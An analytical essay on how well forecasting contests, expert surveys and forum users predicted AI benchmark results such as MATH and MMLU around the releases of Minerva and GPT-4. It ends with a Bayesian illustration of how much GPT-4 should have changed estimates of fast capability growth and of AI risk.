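In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley whose research group had helped create MATH, commissioned a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score any system would reach on each of four tests by 30 June of each of the next four years. They gave probabilities for a range of scores as well as a best guess.

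| Test | What it measures | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Knowledge of 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognizing actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, altered images | Classifying pictures that someone has changed to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

On MATH and MMLU, the results fell outside the ranges that the forecasters had thought 90% likely. They had expected a score of about 52% on MATH in 2025, and Minerva roughly matched that three years early.

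The size of the miss was partly luck, because Google published Minerva on the day the contest's first forecasts came due. If Minerva had come out a day later, the published record would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too high. But the forecasters expected only 21% for June 2023, which would still have been too low.

Perhaps the Hypermind forecasters weren't trying hard, as the prize money averaged about $20 per person for each question. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong track record, about $2,500 to predict the best score on MATH in 2026, and it gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50%. Steinhardt himself had been surprised by how high the Hypermind forecasts for MATH were.

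### Forecasts made after Minerva

In July 2022, Steinhardt and his research group spent an hour making their own forecasts for June 2023, which he explained in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022).

For MATH, he first listed possible improvements to Minerva. A better method than majority voting for choosing among its answers might add 8 points, more mathematical training text 5 and a better-trained base model 4. With these and other changes, he thought a company that tried would probably gain about 21 points. He also projected the trend, assuming that the record, which had risen by 2.9 points a month since March 2021, would keep rising at 60% of that pace. Both methods gave 71%. He then raised his median to 73%, partly because the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, expected 74%.

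For MMLU, he started from the record of 67.5%, which belonged to DeepMind's Chinchilla. On the 19 subjects in science and mathematics, Minerva scored 75.0% and Chinchilla 54.9%. A model as good as Minerva on those subjects and as good as Chinchilla on the other 38 would therefore gain

(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points,

and reach 74.2% without any new idea. Allowing for further progress, he put his median at 82%.

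He also estimated the chance of a year without progress. Developers had published six record-setting language models since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such models arrive at random times at that average rate, the chance of none in a given year is e^(−1.7), or 18%.

GPT-4 set the MMLU record in March 2023 with 86.4%, and a GPT-4 model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on mathematics set the MATH record with 69.6%. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MMLU result fell at the 66th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast and the MATH result at the 41st. He had therefore given a 34% chance to a higher MMLU score, and progress on MATH was slightly slower than he expected. He judged that the Metaculus crowd did a little better than he did. Two results are too few to establish anyone's forecasting skill, but they show that someone who had taken Minerva's results into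 account could have expected roughly these scores eight months before GPT-4's release.

Many forecasters had not taken existing results into account. In July 2022, the Hypermind crowd's median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, below what Steinhardt's hypothetical combination of two existing models would have scored. Flan-PaLM passed that median in October, and GPT-4's score was far outside the crowd's range.

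The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 people. Some were experts in fields such as AI, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of prediction. They made forecasts, tried to persuade one another, and then revised them. In their first forecasts for MATH in 2024, made around the time Minerva came out, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance to a score above 55%. They raised their forecasts later in the year, but not by enough. The tournament's organizers scored the final forecasts three years later, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025). The table shows the probability that each group had given to what happened:

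| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These questions concern 2024 and 2025, so they don't measure surprise at GPT-4. They show that careful forecasters who had seen Minerva's result still expected progress to slow more than it did.

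Forecasters have done better since. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the actual result was 40.7%. But the median forecasts were too low by about 13 points on a test of using a computer and by 20 points on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

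### What AI researchers expected

Most AI researchers never entered a forecasting contest, so the best record of their views before GPT-4 is AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to about 4,300 people who had published at two leading conferences and received 738 responses between June and August 2022. The group had asked nearly identical questions in 2016.

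The questions included when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as writing a high school history essay or folding laundry. Scott Alexander graded both sets of answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), though he admitted that deciding when a milestone has been met is partly a matter of judgment. The 2016 researchers did well, predicting six milestones too early and six too late, with only one result outside their 90% range. Compared with the 2022 answers, nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast, eight of them outside the 90% range, and none came later.

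Some of those nine had already happened. The researchers surveyed in 2022 expected that in 2025 AI would write Python code for standard algorithms such as quicksort, which sorts a list. Alexander dates that achievement to 2021, the year of Codex. The researchers may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already achieved, which could explain that forecast but not their forecasts for five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed. Their median forecasts for those five ranged from four years to ten, with ten for giving good answers to questions that have no definite correct answer.

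Alexander suggests that people without a worked-out view predict that something will happen in a reasonable-sounding number of years, whatever year it is. A researcher who always says AI will write history essays in "a few years" looks prescient in 2016 and foolish in 2022. The two surveys partly fit this idea. If the researchers had always given the same number of years, their predicted dates would have moved six years later between the surveys. The median shift was three years.

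### Guesses about GPT-4 itself

In August 2022, users of LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI, tried to name the least impressive thing GPT-4 wouldn't be able to do. After its release, they returned to the post, *What's the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won't be Able to Do*, and tested some of their predictions. The confidence in the table is the probability each forecaster gave that GPT-4 would fail.

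| GPT-4 will not be able to | Confidence | What users found |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply five-digit numbers | Not stated | It failed when told to work step by step, but succeeded when a user split the work into three prompts |
| Write the letters of a short text in reverse order | 65% | It usually could, and the forecaster conceded |
| Write limericks that reliably rhyme and scan | 80% | Some were good, but the forecaster judged them unreliable |
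| Recognize pictures drawn with typed characters | 85% | It got roughly 20% right, mostly very simple ones |
| Count how often a word occurs in a sentence | Over 60% | It correctly handled a sentence that contains "all" five times |
| Give today's date | 90%, later 80% | It could, because OpenAI puts the date in the prompt |
| Learn a new board game of chess-like complexity as well as a human beginner | 90% | Nobody ran the full test, but it failed at a much simpler game |

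In the simpler game, four pebbles lie on a two-by-two grid. Players take turns removing one pebble or two adjacent ones, and whoever takes the last pebble wins. The second player can always win. If the first player takes two, the second takes the other two. If the first takes one, the second takes the pebble diagonally opposite. The two left are not adjacent, so the first player can remove only one, and the second takes the last. GPT-4 answered that the first player wins.

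These checks are informal. Users often tried a task only once, and some used Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on a version of GPT-4. The contributors were also looking for tasks they expected the model to fail, so it isn't impressive that many of their predictions were correct. Knowing how hard a task is for people did little to help them predict the results. They were wrong about counting words, for example, but mostly right about recognizing simple drawings.

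*GPT-4 prediction*, a post written between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, argues that language models gain abilities in an order that has little to do with how hard people find them. GPT-3 learned to translate well between many pairs of languages at a smaller scale than it needed for fairly simple arithmetic. So people who followed the field closely could have a good idea of GPT-4's exam scores but a poor idea of how it would respond to a particular request.

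### Surprise at GPT-4 in use

Ajeya Cotra, then a grantmaker, argued in mid-2023 that most experts had been surprised. Her post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, drafted with the journalist Kelsey Piper, cites the Hypermind contest, the AI Impacts surveys and statements by prominent researchers. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had expected anything like a human mind to be hundreds of years away, and said that the accelerating progress had "completely caught me off guard". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told a US Senate committee that he and many others had been surprised by the leap made by systems like ChatGPT.

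Cotra accepts that researchers had become better at forecasting MATH and MMLU scores by mid-2022, but she argues that many still failed to anticipate what the models could do in practice. Much of her evidence concerns earlier systems. The contest results predate ChatGPT, and GPT-3.5 had already reached most of the milestones that the surveyed researchers misjudged. Her most direct evidence about GPT-4 comes from private conversations in which, she reports, many researchers said its programming and reasoning had surprised them even after they had used the free version of ChatGPT.

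Nobody can check those conversations, and the people who talk to a grantmaker are not a random sample. But her report is plausible. GPT-4 solved more than twice as many easy LeetCode problems as GPT-3.5, a difference a programmer would notice within an hour. The forecasting contests included no question about it. Researchers also couldn't learn from benchmark forecasts what it is like to give a model real work, and Google did not let the public try PaLM or Minerva in 2022.

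AI Impacts repeated its survey in the fall of 2023 with 2,778 researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. That date had been 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2061 in the 2016 survey.

These dates depend on how the question was asked. Half of the respondents named a year for a given probability, and the other half gave a probability for a given year. In 2023 the first group's answers put the 50% date 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. Even 34 years is less than the 37 in the combined 2022 forecast, so the shift is probably real. It can't be attributed to GPT-4 alone, because ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude came out in the same period. Forecasts for 32 specific tasks moved by an average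 of only one year, which suggests that respondents changed their general impression of the field more than their view of any particular ability.

### How far should GPT-4 have moved an estimate?

Surprise depends on what a person knew beforehand. Putting invented numbers on a claim such as "making language models bigger brings broad ability fast" can illustrate what GPT-4 added for someone who already knew the earlier results.

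Suppose that at the start of 2022 a reader gives this claim a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule says how to revise the odds when evidence arrives:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false).

Codex is already public, and over the next six months PaLM, Flamingo and Minerva appear. The reader judges the whole set of results three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 3 to 4, a probability of 43%.

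When GPT-4 comes out, the reader already expects something like it, having seen Minerva. The reader might put the chance of such a model by the spring of 2023 at 90% if the claim is true and 75% if it is false. The ratio is only 1.2, so the odds become 3.6 to 4, which raises the probability by four points to 47%.

| | Start of 2022 | End of 2022 | After GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the papers as they came out | 20% | 43% | 47% |
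| First looked at the evidence in March 2023 | 20% | 20% | 47% |
| Read the papers, then counted GPT-4 as equally strong new evidence | 20% | 43% | 69% |

The person in the second row learns everything at once and ends up in the same place as the first. The second person is right to move 27 points in one month, but most of that change comes from results that had been public for nine months or more. The person in the third row makes the mistake of counting both Minerva's and GPT-4's mathematics results at full strength. GPT-4's results largely repeat what Minerva had shown, so this counts the same evidence twice.

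On this argument, GPT-4 should have changed the minds of people who had not followed the field, but hardly affected the views of those who had. The benchmark forecasts support this. The largest surprise on any of these tests came from Minerva, nine months before GPT-4, and the best forecasters expected GPT-4's scores after seeing Minerva's results.

A ratio of 1.2 arguably understates how much GPT-4 should have changed minds. A careful skeptic in 2022 could have accepted every published result and still doubted that broad ability was near, because the skills were spread over several systems and often depended on special training or many attempts. That skeptic might have seen only a 45% chance that one general model would match all those results on the first attempt within a year. If believers in the claim put that chance at 90%, the ratio is 2, and GPT-4 raises the reader's probability for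 the claim from 43% to 60%.

GPT-4 could also have provided evidence against the trend. With the original numbers, a disappointing model was 10% likely if the claim is true and 25% likely if it is false, so a disappointing result would have cut the reader's estimate from 43% to 23%, while success raised it by four points. Steinhardt had given a stalled year an 18% chance. OpenAI's accurate forecast of GPT-4's loss is further evidence that the trend had continued.

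The right ratio depends on the ability. For exam knowledge, the lower figure seems about right, because the Metaculus crowd had come close to predicting GPT-4's performance. For first-attempt programming and the use of unfamiliar tools, I would be wary of a ratio as low as 1.2, since no public forecast from 2022 covered either one and the programming had surprised Cotra's researchers.

Becoming more confident that abilities will grow quickly should raise a person's estimate of the danger by a smaller amount. Suppose the reader puts the chance of a catastrophe from AI at 10% if the claim about scaling is true and 2% if it is false. Raising their confidence in the claim from 43% to 47% then raises the overall risk from 5.4% to 5.8%. For the person who first looked in March 2023, the risk rises from 3.6% to 5.8%. Anyone whose estimate rose much more than that must also have changed their mind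 about how dangerous capable systems would be, and GPT-4's test scores provide little evidence about that.

The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between how accurate the tournament's participants were on short-term questions and how likely they thought a global catastrophe was. AI researchers' answers about risk changed much less than the dates they predicted for AI milestones. In 2022, 48% of respondents to AI Impacts' survey gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. In the fall of 2023, Grace and colleagues found a share between 38% and 51%, depending on how they worded the question.
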